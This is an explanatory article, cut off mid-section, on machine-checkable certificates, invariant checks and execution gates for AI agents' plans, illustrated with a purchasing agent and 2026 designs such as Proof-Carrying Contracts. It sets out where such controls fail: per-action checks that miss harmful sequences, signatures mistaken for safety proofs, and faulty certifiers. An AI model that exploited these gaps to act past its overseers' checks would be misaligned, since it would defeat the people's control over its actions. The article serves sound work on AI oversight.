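# Safety certificates and audit trails for AI-generated plans: what they can and cannot guarantee

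## What it means to certify a plan

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that operates other software to carry out tasks such as booking a flight, paying an invoice or changing files on a server. Many agents draw up a plan before they act, and the people responsible for them want to know whether the plan stays within the limits they have set. One way to find out is to require a certificate with the plan. A certificate is evidence that a second, much smaller program can use to confirm that the plan stays within those limits. This check doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the plan or whether the agent is reliable. The technique was developed in the 1990s as a way for an operating system to decide whether to run code from an untrusted source.

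What it means to certify a plan became a practical question once AI agents began to make payments, send messages and delete files, because a person can ignore bad advice but often cannot reverse a payment or recover a deleted file. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) points out that signatures and logs cannot show in advance that an action will meet its conditions.

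### The parts, in one example

A company gives a purchasing agent 1,000 euros. The agent proposes to pay 400 euros to supplier A, 350 to supplier B and 200 to supplier C. The company has set two constraints: total spending never exceeds 1,000 euros, and the agent pays only approved suppliers.

A **plan** is a sequence of actions proposed for execution, here the three payments in that order. A plan can also branch, for example by ordering from D if B has no stock. A **state** is the set of recorded facts that the check uses at one moment of the plan. This example needs only three: how much the agent has spent, whom it has paid, and which suppliers the company has approved. The state leaves out everything else about the company.

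The **action model** describes when an action is allowed and what it may change. For this agent it can be very short. A payment of *a* euros to supplier *x* raises the amount spent by *a*, adds *x* to the list of suppliers paid, and changes nothing else. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form that researchers in automated planning use for such models. Each action has preconditions, a set of facts it makes true, a set of facts it makes false, and a cost. Any fact outside those two sets stays the same. This convention keeps models short, but it is a strong claim about the world.

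The **specification** is the full set of constraints against which the checker tests the plan, together with the definitions they depend on, such as which list counts as the approved one. Both constraints in the example are **invariants**, conditions that must hold in every state the plan passes through. In symbols, every state must satisfy *spent* ≤ 1,000 and *paid* ⊆ *approved*. Dold and colleagues use "invariant" more strictly, for a property that every permitted action preserves, whatever the plan. The spending limit is not an invariant in their sense, because the action model above allows a single payment of 1,200 euros, so the checker has to examine this particular plan to show that the limit holds.

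The **checker** is the program that accepts or rejects a certificate, and the **certificate** is the evidence it uses. For a plan as simple as this one, the plan itself is nearly all the evidence needed. Given the starting state, the checker can add up the payments one at a time and look up each supplier. Planning researchers routinely check plans this way. Dold and colleagues note that a plan serves as its own certificate of correctness and that existing validation tools can check it.

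Other claims about the same plan need more evidence. Suppose the agent adds that no cheaper set of purchases would meet the company's needs. Checking the three payments cannot confirm this, because the claim is about every plan the agent did not propose. The certificates that Dold and colleagues designed for such claims describe a set of situations, each a state paired with the cost of reaching it. The proof shows that the starting situation is in the set, that no action leads out of the set, and that no situation in the set reaches the goal for less than the claimed cost. Because a plan can satisfy every constraint and still cost more than necessary, a buyer who reads "certified plan" should ask which property the certificate covers.

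An **audit trail** is a record of what the agent proposed, what the checker checked, who approved it and what the agent then did, designed to be hard to alter without detection. Ordinary tamper-evident logs protect the record of execution. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a design for governing agents' actions that also ties the authorisation, the effect and the material needed for a replay into the same record. The difference in timing between a certificate and an audit trail matters more than the difference in format. The company can read a certificate before the money moves, but it can read most of an audit trail only afterwards.

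### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose the purchasing agent chose its three payments from 30 offers. It could take or leave each offer, which gives more than a billion combinations, and a good choice also depends on prices, delivery times and quality. The checker only has to add three numbers and look up three names, whether the agent searched well, searched badly or guessed.

Greatest common divisors are a simpler example of the same gap. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 400 and 350 is 50, and also supplies the equation 50 = 1 × 400 − 1 × 350. Anyone can verify that 50 divides both numbers. The equation proves that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 400 and 350 must also divide their difference, which is 50. The reader can check the answer without knowing how the program found it.

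Checking a plan is easier than finding one only if somebody has devised a form of evidence that is short, easy to check and obviously sufficient. For some problems, nobody has found a good one. Where such evidence exists, the search can use methods that nobody fully understands, because users need to trust only the checker, a program that a person can read in an afternoon.

### From proof-carrying code to certifying algorithms

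The first influential version of the idea applied to programs. In the mid-1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University studied operating systems that let users install small programs inside the kernel, the system's core, where a faulty program can damage everything else. Their test case was the packet filter, a routine that picks out the network traffic a given application wants. The usual protection was to supervise the filter while it ran, which slowed it down.

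*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) moved safety checks from run time to before the program runs. The kernel publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, the policy included the rules that the program may read only the packet and a small scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. A fixed procedure turns any submitted program into a logical formula, and if the formula is true, no instruction in the program can break the policy. The programmer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program. The kernel then recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it.

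This recomputation ties the proof to the code. If someone alters the program in transit, its formula will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer prove it. In the rare case where the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy, so the kernel's safety guarantee still holds.

In the experiment, generating a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help. Checking a proof took roughly 1 to 3 milliseconds on hardware of the time, using a checker of about five pages of C code. After this check, the filters ran about ten times faster than filters under the standard supervised method.

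*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out more of the technical details and theorems behind the method that Necula and Lee had named proof-carrying code in 1996. Necula contrasted it with digital signatures, which he considered weak because they depend on "personal authority", and trusted people and the compilers they write can still make mistakes. However, proof-carrying code requires someone to produce the proof, and he thought his way of doing so was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size.

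A second line of work applied the principle to answers instead of programs. Its best-known episode involved LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, which contained a routine for deciding whether a network of points and lines can be drawn flat without lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers a network that the routine had classified as impossible to draw this way, together with such a drawing of it. The algorithm was correct and well known, but the implementation had a fault, which the developers took some days to find. They concluded that a yes or no alone was not enough for such a question.

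*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) develops the lesson into a general approach. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a witness *w*, the paper's other word for a certificate. The checker receives all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. In LEDA, the routine for one hard matching problem was 280 lines long and its checker was 26. For the drawing problem, the routine was 900 lines long and the checker was 130.

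Two of their requirements carry over directly to plans. The witness must be easy to check, and there must be a simple argument for why a valid witness proves the answer correct. A complete record of everything the program did meets the first requirement but fails the second, because it supports the answer only if the program was correct. An agent's transcript of its own reasoning has the same defect, so it is not a certificate, though it may be useful to an investigator.

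The checker must also have the original input, in a copy that the program being checked cannot change. If a checker for a sorting program confirmed only that the output was in order, a program that threw away half the list would pass, so the checker must also compare the output with the original list. For the purchasing agent, the checker must read the budget and the list of approved suppliers from the company's own records, never from the agent's summary of them.

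In proof-carrying code, Necula's proofs cover every run of a program that starts under the agreed conditions. The witness that McConnell and colleagues describe for certifying algorithms covers only one output for one input, so it doesn't show whether the program will be right next time. A certificate for the three payments is of this narrower kind. If the agent changes the second payment to 420 euros, it needs a new certificate, which it will not get because the total would be 1,020 euros.

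Later researchers applied the idea to actions in the world. In *Certified Control*, by Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), a self-driving car's main controller attaches evidence to each proposed action, such as a selection of laser readings showing that the road ahead is clear, and a small monitor checks that evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, made the argument for AI in general. They argued that even a system nobody understands could be required to prove that its recommended actions are safe, and that the proof could be checked whatever the system's aims, since no degree of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. They also expected machine learning to find the proofs, a task whose difficulty had worried Necula. The argument is strong, but it guarantees only that the theorem is true, not that it describes anything people care about. Several designs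 from 2026 apply the scheme to the individual actions of software agents.

### Three things called a certificate

The word has at least three established uses, and confusing them is an easy way to overrate a document.

A machine-checkable proof is the kind described so far. Its authority comes from its content, and it makes no difference who produced it.

A signed statement records that a particular person or system approved something. If the company's finance director signs the purchasing plan, anyone with the right key can confirm that the signature is hers and that nobody has changed the plan since. The signature would verify just as well on a plan that spent 1,050 euros. Software documentation sometimes fails to distinguish this kind of check from a check that the plan is safe. *Module certificate*, a page documenting a small software package, describes a "safety certificate" with a function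 that checks whether the certificate's content matches its hash, a short fingerprint computed from that content. This check detects tampering but doesn't test whether the certificate's statements are true.

A regulator's conformity document covers a product or an installation, usually after experts have examined evidence about its design. Tegmark and Omohundro use the approval of new drugs as their comparison. Jackson and colleagues mention that Britain requires a safety case, a structured argument that a design is safe, for critical systems such as nuclear power plants. Purchasing software could have a sound document of this kind and still propose an unaffordable plan, because nobody assessed that particular plan.

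Some uses of "certificate" are looser. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the word for a report on work an agent has completed. Six language-model roles compile the report, directed by a conventional program. The report keeps its evidence, so a reader can replay and dispute it. On 445 recorded runs of a programming benchmark, the method beat the strongest competing language-model judge. The report is a better basis for a decision than a score alone, but its verdict depends partly on the judgement of language models, which proof checkers are meant to avoid.

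"Certificate sheet" has no standard definition at all. It is a descriptive label for a readable page that gathers what a person would want to see in one place. For the purchasing plan it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan | Pay A 400 euros, then B 350, then C 200 |
| Starting state | Nothing spent; nobody paid; budget and approved list read from company records |
| Constraints | Total spending never exceeds 1,000 euros; only approved suppliers receive payment |
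| Assumptions | Payments are the only way the agent can spend; the approved list is current |
| Evidence | Running total after each payment; list entry for each supplier |
| Result | Accepted; final total 950 euros |

The sheet is for people to read and should be backed by a certificate that the checker can verify. Without one, even a neat sheet shows only that someone filled in a form.

### The form of the guarantee

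Every guarantee of this kind is conditional, and the condition has three parts:

*If the checker is sound, the model is right, and the agent executes the plan as certified, then the written constraints hold.*

A checker is sound if it accepts no certificate for a false statement. An unsound one might mishandle negative amounts and let a payment of minus 300 euros offset other payments. The model is right if it includes every state change that execution can produce and the recorded state matches the world. For example, money recorded as available must be in the account. The agent executes the plan as certified if the payments that reach the bank have the same amounts, recipients and order as those the checker processed.

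In the early work, Necula and Lee's safety theorem holds for a program that starts in a state satisfying the agreed precondition, which the kernel must make true. The theorem also concerns an abstract description of the processor, which has to match the real chip in the relevant respects. Among the recent designs for agents, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lists what the parties must still trust, known as the trusted base: a small proof checker, the software between the agent and its tools, and the tools' descriptions of the world. The main benefit is that the agent is not in the trusted base. A named party can inspect and answer for each item that is, which no one can do for a large language model's judgement.

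The word "written" limits the conclusion as much as the three conditions do. Gabbay stresses that a certificate proves only the formal claim. It doesn't show that the policy was well chosen. If the company forgot to require delivery before June, a plan that delivers the goods in August can still be certified.

If the checker accepts a plan and the conditions hold, the plan keeps its constraints, but a rejection doesn't prove that the plan breaks one, because the plan may be fine and the evidence faulty. The company can safely refuse to pay whenever the checker rejects a plan, though it will sometimes turn down a good one.

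## Checking that every step keeps the constraints

Before any money moves, a checker can work through the purchasing plan in simulation, one payment at a time. It begins with the initial state and confirms that every invariant holds there. Then it repeats four steps for each action:

1. Test whether the current state meets the action's preconditions. If it doesn't, reject the plan.
2. Apply the action's effects to get the next state.
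3. Evaluate every invariant in that state. If one fails, reject the plan.
4. Record the result and go on to the next action.

If the plan is supposed to reach a goal, the checker tests for the goal after the last action.

In the notation of Dold and colleagues, a state *s* is the set of facts that are true. An action *a* is applicable if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that all its preconditions are among those facts. The next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), so the checker removes the facts that the action makes false and then adds the facts that it makes true. The order matters only if an action deletes and adds the same fact, which Dold and colleagues rule out. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, restated the definitions for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but allowed such actions and treated the fact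 as true afterward. Two checkers that handle this case differently could give different verdicts on the same plan.

For the three payments, the check produces this record:

| Step | Action | Spent | Spent ≤ 1,000? | All paid suppliers approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | Yes | Yes (nobody paid yet) |
| 1 | Pay A 400 euros | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Pay B 350 euros | 750 | Yes | Yes |
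| 3 | Pay C 200 euros | 950 | Yes | Yes |

The table is an invariant-checking trace. Anyone who doubts a row can recompute it from the row above.

Checking only the last row would miss a limit broken partway through. Suppose a different plan consists of a payment of 700 euros, then one of 400, and then a refund of 200. Total spending ends at 900 euros, but it reaches 1,100 after the second payment, which breaks the company's rule that spending never exceeds 1,000.

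The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan, provided the checker carries the running total forward. If it added up the whole list again at every row, the work would grow with the square of the plan's length. A plan with *n* actions passes through *n* + 1 states, so a checker with *k* invariants makes *n* precondition tests and (*n* + 1) × *k* invariant evaluations. Here that means 3 tests and 8 evaluations. Branches add more work because each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths. Ten in a row can give 1,024 paths, although the checker can merge paths that arrive at the same state.

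Planning researchers have had standard tools for checking plans for more than twenty years. VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003, served as the validator for the International Planning Competition. It reads problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers use to write action models and goals. It then checks whether a plan solves the problem and calculates the plan's cost. INVAL, by Patrik Haslum, is an independent validator for the same language, which is useful because validators can have faults too.

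A basic planning problem specifies a goal but doesn't constrain the states along the way, so somebody has to add the company's constraints. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) describes two ways to do this. PDDL3, a later version of the planning language PDDL, accepts a constraint of the form "(always C)". In other versions that allow facts defined by rules, whoever writes the problem can define C as such a fact and add it to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. C is then checked in every state of the plan, because each state either comes before an action or is the final one.

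### Plans as programs

A compiler can check plans in place of a validator. *Proof-carrying plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2019) writes plans as programs in the programming language Agda. In most languages, a type specifies something simple, such as that a function takes a number and returns text. In Agda, a type can specify that a plan leads from one set of facts to another, and the compiler accepts a program of that type only if the plan does so. This relies on the Curry-Howard correspondence, which treats logical statements as types and their proofs as programs.

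In the paper's example, a robot has three blocks, *a*, *b* and *c*, on a table and must build a tower with *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*. The plan is to pick up *b*, put it on *c*, pick up *a* and put it on *b*. Two typing rules are enough to check it. The first requires the current state to contain the next action's preconditions, and the rest of the plan to be well typed from the state that action produces. The second requires the state at the end of the plan to contain every goal fact.

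The robot can pick up *b* only if its hand is empty, *b* is on the table and nothing is on top of *b*. The initial state contains all three facts, and the updated state records that the robot is holding *b*. A plan that began by putting *b* on *c* would not compile, because the initial state doesn't contain the fact that the robot is holding *b*.

Type-checking therefore goes through the same loop as a validator. Planners usually find a plan in one language, and other software then interprets it or translates it into executable code, which can introduce more errors. The advantage of the system that Schwaab and colleagues built is that the object that passes the check is itself a program a computer can run.

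The prototype would need extending before it could handle the purchasing plan conveniently. Its formulas combine yes-or-no facts using "and" and "not", with no arithmetic, so they can't directly express a running total. Its types also describe only the start and end of a plan, so a limit that must hold throughout would have to go into the preconditions of every action, as in PDDL.

### From one plan to every plan

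A company whose agent makes hundreds of small purchases a day might not want a fresh certificate for each plan. It might prefer to prove once that no sequence of allowed payments can break the limit. The usual tool for this is an inductive invariant, a condition φ that passes three checks:

- φ holds in the initial state.
- If φ holds in a state and the action model allows a step from there, φ also holds in the next state.
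- Wherever φ holds, the safety property that people care about holds too.

The first two checks guarantee that φ holds in every state that allowed steps can reach, however many steps are taken. Together with the third, they guarantee that all of these states are safe.

If φ is the spending limit itself, *spent* ≤ 1,000, the first check passes because nothing has been spent at the start. The third check passes trivially because φ and the safety property are the same. The second check fails because the action model used so far lets the agent pay any amount at any time. For example, if the agent has spent 950 euros, a payment of 100 brings the total to 1,050.

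Giving the payment action the precondition *spent* + *a* ≤ 1,000, where *a* is the payment amount, fixes this. The total after the payment is *spent* + *a*, so the precondition guarantees that the limit still holds. With this change, the proof covers every plan any agent could propose. But the proof is about an action model that contains the precondition, so it applies to the real payment system only if that system refuses any payment that fails the precondition.

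Often the safety property is true but too weak to pass the second check by itself. Suppose the payment system keeps a separate figure, *remaining*, which starts at 1,000 euros. The system allows a payment of *a* euros only if *a* ≤ *remaining*, and then subtracts *a* from *remaining*. Spending can never exceed 1,000 euros, but *spent* ≤ 1,000 still fails the second check. This is because the check covers every state in which *spent* ≤ 1,000, including states that never occur, such as one with 900 euros spent and 500 remaining. In that state the system would allow a payment of 300 euros, which would bring the total to 1,200.

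The stronger condition that *spent* + *remaining* = 1,000 and *remaining* ≥ 0 solves the problem. Each payment moves an amount from *remaining* to *spent*, so the sum stays the same, and the precondition keeps *remaining* from falling below zero. It follows that *spent* never exceeds the limit of 1,000. It makes sense for the certificate to include a condition like this, because finding one can take ingenuity but checking it is routine.

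Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* shows the three checks in a working tool. Kind 2 is a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever violate a stated property. Its documentation uses the example of a small component with two inputs and one output. The output starts at 1, and at each later step it is the larger of its previous value and the sum of the current inputs. The property is that the output is positive whenever both inputs are.

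Kind 2 writes a script that runs a separate solver to look for a counterexample to each check. The script labels the checks "base case", "1-inductive case" and "property subsumption", and the solver returns "unsat" for all three, meaning that no counterexample exists. This is because two positive inputs have a positive sum and, after the first step, the output is never smaller than the sum.

The "1" in the second label is the value of *k* in the certificate, which is a pair (*k*, φ). When *k* is 1, any state that satisfies φ must be followed by another that does. When *k* is larger, the solver checks the first *k* states directly, then shows that any *k* consecutive states that satisfy φ must be followed by another that does. Some conditions pass only with a larger *k*.

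When a system can violate a property, most model checkers produce a sequence of steps leading to the violation, which anyone can replay, but when they judge a system safe, most give no evidence to check. Kind 2 issues a certificate for the safe verdict and a second one to show that it translated the user's model faithfully into its internal form. Without the second certificate, all three checks could succeed even if the translation was wrong.

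### Continuous motion

A robot passes through infinitely many states between any two rows of a table. For systems like this, engineers use a barrier certificate, a function *B* that assigns a number to every state. Suppose the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* stands for disturbances such as wind or a slippery floor. *B* must meet three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
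- *B*(*x*) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇*B*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *w*) ≤ 0 for every state and every disturbance in the assumed range, which means that *B* never increases as the system moves.

*B* starts at or below zero and never rises, so it can never become positive. Since *B* is positive in every unsafe state, the system can never reach one. The condition *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 serves as the inductive invariant.

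Suppose, for example, that a warehouse robot rolls towards a wall at speed *v* from distance *d*, and its brakes slow it by at least *b* metres per second every second. Let *B* = *v*² − 2*bd*, which is positive whenever the robot reaches the wall while still moving. If the actual rate of braking is β, then *B* changes at the rate 2*v*(*b* − β), which cannot be positive because β is at least *b*. So *B* only needs to be calculated once, and if it is negative at the start, the robot will stop before the wall. With *b* = 2, a speed of 2 metres per second and a distance of 1.5 metres, *B* is 4 − 6 = −2, and the robot stops in time. But if a wet floor reduces the braking below 2, the third condition fails and the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

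Many modern motion planners are neural networks with millions of parameters. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*, note that tools for verifying neural networks can handle only a few hundred neurons. They therefore leave the planner unverified and instead verify how a network of at most about 100 neurons behaves when it steers the robot along one plan the planner has produced.

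For each time step, the method computes a box containing every state the robot could be in if it starts anywhere within a small region and faces any disturbance up to a known size. The plan passes if every box lies inside the safe region and the last one also lies inside the goal. This is like the table for the three payments, except that each row holds a set of states instead of one. The boxes are larger than necessary, so the method can reject a safe plan, but it will not accept an unsafe one as long as the model of the robot and the bound on disturbances are right.

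### Uncertain results and hidden facts

A checker may also need to track sets of possible states when an agent makes purchases. Suppose supplier B adds a delivery charge of between 0 and 60 euros, and the agent learns the amount only when it pays. The total is then between 750 and 810 euros after the second payment, and between 950 and 1,010 after the third. The checker has to reject the plan because the total could exceed the budget, even though most possible charges would keep it within budget.

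The agent can repair the plan by adding a branch. After paying B, it reads the total spent and pays C only if that total is at most 800 euros. Both branches stay within the limit for every possible charge, so the checker can accept the plan.

A branch helps only if the agent can observe the fact that the branch depends on. Suppose the agent sends the 400 euros to supplier A and the connection fails before the bank confirms the payment. The agent has now spent either 0 or 400 euros and cannot tell which. Planning researchers use the term "belief state" for the set of states that fit everything observed so far. Preconditions and invariants have to hold in every state in this set. If the agent pays A again and then pays B and C, it will have spent either 950 or 1,350 euros, so the checker must reject that plan. In a better plan, the agent first looks up the payment in the bank's records, which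 reduces the set to one state.

Belief states can become very large. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, so practical checkers describe the set compactly, for example by giving a range for each quantity, as the robot's boxes do. In the type system of Schwaab and colleagues, each state lists the facts known to be true and the facts known to be false, and leaves out the rest. A plan that type-checks from such a list works in every world that fits the list.

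Sometimes no useful plan is safe under every possible outcome, and the most anyone can certify is a probability, which is a much weaker guarantee. If each of 50 independent steps keeps a constraint with probability 0.99, the whole plan keeps it with probability of only about 0.61. Nath and colleagues add that one popular statistical method assumes a similarity between new and old data that controlled systems often lack.

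### Limits that depend on history

Suppose a company lets an agent query a protected database no more than five times within a certain period. The agent proposes six queries, each permitted on its own. A check that looks at each query separately will approve all six, even though together they break the limit. Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, use this example to prove that a sequence of permitted actions can be impermissible as a whole. They also mention trading, where every order can pass its own check while the orders together exceed a limit on the firm's total exposure. They conclude that certification should cover the whole proposed sequence. This applies to any design that attaches a proof to each tool call separately.

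Checking step by step can still work if the state records enough history. If the state includes a count of the queries made so far, and each query has the precondition *queries* < 5, then *queries* ≤ 5 is an inductive invariant, just as the spending limit is, and a sixth query would fail its precondition.

To enforce a limit of five queries in any one-hour period, the state must hold the times of the last five queries rather than just a count. The agent can make another query only when the oldest of the five is more than an hour old. If a manager must approve a payment before the agent makes it, the check needs a recorded approval tied to that payment.

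The designer therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the past the state should record. Some rules also require something to happen eventually, such as the agent sending a receipt for every payment. The checker has to test these rules at the end of the plan, because a missing receipt could still be sent before then.

### Showing that no plan exists, or that none is cheaper

An agent may also report that it cannot meet a request within the rules, or that its plan is the cheapest available. The recipient cannot tell whether this is true or the agent stopped searching too early.

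An inductive invariant can prove such a claim. Suppose the company needs three parts and has two offers for each: 400 or 430 euros for the first part, 350 or 380 for the second, and 200 or 260 for the third. The agent claims that 950 euros is the lowest possible total. Let φ be the condition that the amount spent is at least the sum of the lowest prices of the parts bought so far. φ holds at the start because both figures are zero. Buying a part adds at least its lowest price to the amount spent and at most that price to the sum, so every purchase preserves φ. Once the company has all three parts, φ implies that it has spent at least 950 euros.

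There are 48 ways to buy each part once, counting the choice of supplier and the order of purchase. The argument covers them all without listing any. It also proves that no plan can succeed on a 900-euro budget.

The lower-bound certificates of Dold and colleagues have this structure. The certificates express φ as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between a weighted sum of yes-or-no variables and a number, such as 400*x* + 350*y* + 200*z* ≥ 950. This form suits reasoning about costs. Each certificate consists of φ and three proofs, one for each condition that φ must meet. VeriPB, an existing proof checker, checks the proofs. A validator such as VAL supplies the cost of the plan, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the cost reported by the planner.

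They also showed how A*, a standard search algorithm, can produce such a certificate as it searches. A* explores states in order of *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of reaching a state and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. When A* stops with a plan of cost *B*, the certificate lists the states it explored, with their costs. For each state that A* reached but didn't explore, the method that produced the estimate must supply a proof that any route to the goal through that state costs at least *B*. Because *B* isn't known until the search ends, the planner puts placeholders in its log and fills them in afterwards.

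The abstract describes the extra work as "modest overhead", but the support for this is a theorem. Dold and colleagues prove that logging multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant, provided the proofs about the estimates also add no more than a constant factor. They show how to meet this condition for two well-known estimation methods. They report no experiments, and the theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant, which could be 2 or 200.

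Better figures are available for satisfiability solving, a related and more mature field in which programs decide whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, 2025) reports that writing proofs there takes roughly 10 per cent of the solving time or less. Checking a proof can take up to about ten times as long as solving the problem, but it is still worthwhile because the checker is a much simpler program than the solver.

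A certificate format can contain a mistake, so Traytel produced a machine-checked proof that a valid certificate for the bound *B* implies that every plan costs at least *B*. According to *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, the entry for this work in an archive of formal proofs, the AI models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash formalised the material up to that theorem while Traytel steered them. Claude Fable 5 formalised the rest with little interaction. The formal proof doesn't cover how long certificates are, so it doesn't confirm the claim about overhead.

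Hardware engineers face almost the same problem when they want to show that a circuit can never enter a bad state, but they use a different kind of certificate, as Helmert and Schindler explain. A planning certificate includes the proofs of its three conditions, so a checker can verify it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A hardware certificate is a second circuit without proofs, so the checker has to establish the necessary conditions itself. That task is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

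The 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition was the first to require certificates, and checking them usually took a fraction of the time the model checkers had needed. The checks also found 21 invalid certificates. Without the requirement, nobody would have known that this evidence was faulty, though an invalid certificate doesn't show that the circuit is unsafe.

Helmert and Schindler also proved that converting a planning certificate into a hardware one doesn't increase its size exponentially. Hardware certificates may be more expressive because they can add memory that records something about the path so far, like the counter for database queries. It is still an open question whether planning certificates would benefit from the same feature. The simple loop also doesn't handle actions that take time and can overlap. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning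 Problems* (2025) addresses problems of this type.

Even a valid proof that a request is impossible may not show people what to change. *Why Not?* (2026) describes certificates for mission planning with groups of satellites, where an operator may want to know why the schedule left out a particular order. Each certificate is a small set of constraints, usually two or three, that together block the order. Extracting the certificates for a typical batch took under 15 seconds. The comparison method produced explanations afterwards, without using the solver's reasoning. In 29 per cent of cases it cited constraints that were not the cause, and when several kinds of constraint had combined to block an order, it never identified all of them. However, the test of correctness used only one constructed problem, and mission operators have not yet tried the explanations in their work.

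## Designs that let an agent act only with a certificate

A checker can't protect the company if the agent can pay suppliers without going through it. Several designs from 2026 therefore put a separate program between the agent and its tools. That program holds the passwords, the money or the network connection, and carries out an action only if the request includes the right certificate.

The designs differ in what needs a certificate. Proposal–Certification–Execution certifies a whole sequence of actions before the first one runs. Proof-Carrying Contracts requires a new mathematical proof for every action. Proof-Carrying Agent Actions attaches a record of approvals and evidence to each action and, despite its name, involves no mathematical proof.

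### Certifying the whole sequence

Proposal–Certification–Execution comes from Liu Yanglet and colleagues, who used the example of six database queries to show that permitted actions can add up to a breach. In their design, a generator, usually a language model, proposes a trace. A certifier, which they call a Permissibility Machine, checks the trace against the policy and either issues a certificate, rejects the trace, or passes the case to a person or a stronger certifier. An executor carries out the trace only if it has a certificate.

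A trace in this sense is a plan together with its supporting documents. Besides the steps, it lists the sources the agent used, the approvals it obtained, its credentials and its calculations. The certificate is a bundle with up to nine parts, which cover:

- who the agent is acting for
- its authority to act
- its sources
- the policy clauses that apply
- risk limits
- calculations that someone can repeat
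- privacy
- human approval
- the version of the policy in force

For the purchasing plan, the part on risk limits would show that the total stays within 1,000 euros, and the part on authority would show that the agent is allowed to spend from this budget. The policy specifies which parts each trace needs.

The supporting documents matter because an agent can reach a correct result in an unacceptable way. Liu Yanglet and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports that a company's gross margin improved. The statement may be true even though the agent compared two different reporting periods or cited a filing that doesn't exist. Checking the final sentence would not reveal these errors, but a certificate would have to identify the filing, the periods, the units and the formula.

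The certifier can be a proof checker, a policy engine, an outside auditor or a human reviewer. This flexibility makes the design easier to adopt, but it also means that "certified" can refer to anything from a mathematical proof to a manager's approval. The design rules out only self-approval, so an agent can't certify its own proposal by adding "this trace is permissible" to it.

The amount of evidence depends on the risk:

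| Tier | Kind of action | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | No outside effect | A log entry |
| C1 | Low-risk information | A brief record of where it came from |
| C2 | A claim made to a client or in research | Evidence and sources |
| C3 | Use of sensitive data or tools | Access rights, purpose and privacy |
| C4 | A regulated or irreversible action | Authorisation, policy, risk and audit evidence |
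| C5 | An action with systemic effects or high liability | Review by an outside body, a person or a regulator |

The three payments would probably fall into tier C4, because the company may not be able to get the money back. Whoever assigns the tiers has to consider the whole sequence, since ten small payments can do as much damage as one large one.

The design has a safety theorem. Let *P* be the set of traces that the policy permits and *Q* the set that the certifier accepts. Assume that the certifier is sound, so that *Q* ⊆ *P*, and that the executor accepts only traces in *Q*. Then every trace the executor accepts is in *P*. This follows directly from the two assumptions. The theorem is correct, but the difficult part is building a sound certifier, and Liu Yanglet and colleagues don't build one. A second theorem extends the result to what the agent did, if execution also matches the certified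 trace.

Their measures of how well a certifier works are more useful. Suppose the generator proposes many traces. Some fraction of them is impermissible. The certifier fails to certify another fraction that is permissible, and it may wrongly certify a few that are not. The yield, the fraction that receives a certificate, is then:

yield = 1 − impermissible − missed + wrongly certified

If the purchasing agent proposes 1,000 plans and 100 of them break the policy, the impermissible fraction is 0.10. If the certifier also rejects 150 of the 900 good plans, the missed fraction is 150 out of 1,000, or 0.15. A sound certifier never certifies a plan that breaks the policy, so the yield is 1 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0 = 0.75, or 750 plans. The company can therefore use about 83 per cent of its 900 good plans.

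Now suppose the certifier has a fault and accepts 20 of the 100 bad plans. The yield rises to 0.77, even though the certifier has become worse, and about 2.6 per cent of the plans that run (20 out of 770) break the policy. A high yield advertised by a vendor could therefore be partly the result of a defect. To check, the company needs another way to find out which plans were permissible, such as having experts review a sample.

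### Proving one call at a time

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, proposes that two parties write their agreement as a formal contract, which a program called the Airlock enforces. The agent runs inside the Airlock, which holds any money or documents the contract covers and provides the agent's only connection to the outside world. The agent reasons and calls tools as usual, but each call must include a proof that the call complies with the contract.

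Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints:

- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds 300 euros as the agency's fee. The ratings come from an "expert", a specific AI model and prompt that both parties chose when they signed. The constraint therefore applies only to the recorded rating, and a hotel could still get an undeserved 7 with a flattering description.

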